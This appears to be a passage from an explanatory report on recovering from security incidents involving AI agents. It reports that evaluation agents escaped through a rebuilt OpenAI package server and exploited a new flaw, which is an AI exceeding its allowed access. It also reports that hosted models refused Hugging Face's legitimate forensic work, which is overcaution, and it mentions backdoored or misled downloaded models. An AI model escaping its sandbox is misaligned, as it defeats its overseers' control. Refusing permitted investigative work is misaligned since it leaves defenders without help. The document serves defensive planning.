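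OpenAI's experience shows how a quick rebuild can fail. The company brought a new package server online early on 6 July, after removing the shared credential and blocking the vulnerable paths it knew about. Cyber evaluations resumed the next day, before OpenAI had found out what else the agents could do. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had again reached the internet through the new server and exploited a previously unknown flaw in it.

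Grafana Labs was more cautious after its 2025 incident, restoring its automation only after replacing all credentials and running new security scans. OpenAI later also adopted a stricter approach, approving each type of work separately and attaching restrictions to it.

A rebuilt defensive agent can start by giving advice while the fallback stays in charge. If it handles test attacks and real alerts well, the owner can let it isolate laptops again, and later restore its authority over servers. Each stage leaves the network on a weaker defence for longer. An attacker could also block the agent's return by triggering an alarm at every stage, so the owner should decide beforehand what evidence clears the agent and who may approve its return despite an unresolved alarm.

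### What defends the network in the meantime

The fallback for urgent containment can be simple. Fixed EDR rules can isolate a laptop when they detect known ransomware, and an on-call analyst can handle less certain cases. Investigating a large attack without AI is harder, as Hugging Face discovered in July 2026.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacking agents. Its responders first used leading models through commercial services. The work required submitting real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later named Anthropic's Opus and Fable as models that had "refused a large part of that work".

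The responders switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on Hugging Face's own computers. They used it to reconstruct the timeline, identify the credentials the attackers had touched and separate real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Using its own computers also kept the attackers' data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

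Hugging Face advises other defenders to prepare for an incident by choosing and vetting a model they can run themselves. That is good advice for a company with enough hardware and staff, but most companies have less of both than Hugging Face, which is an AI company. A small hospital might instead arrange help from an incident-response firm that already has such a model running.

This was a fallback for forensic work, so it doesn't show that GLM-5.2 could safely take over an agent's power to isolate machines. Like any other model, a downloaded one can contain a backdoor or be misled by a planted message. The model needs only a read-only copy of the telemetry to review old alerts.

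The company should practise using the fallback regularly under realistic conditions. In a drill, it can switch off the main agent without warning, run a few test attacks and measure how long people and fixed rules take to contain them. The forensic part of the drill should include real malware samples on an isolated machine, because a hosted model that answers general security questions may still refuse to analyse them.
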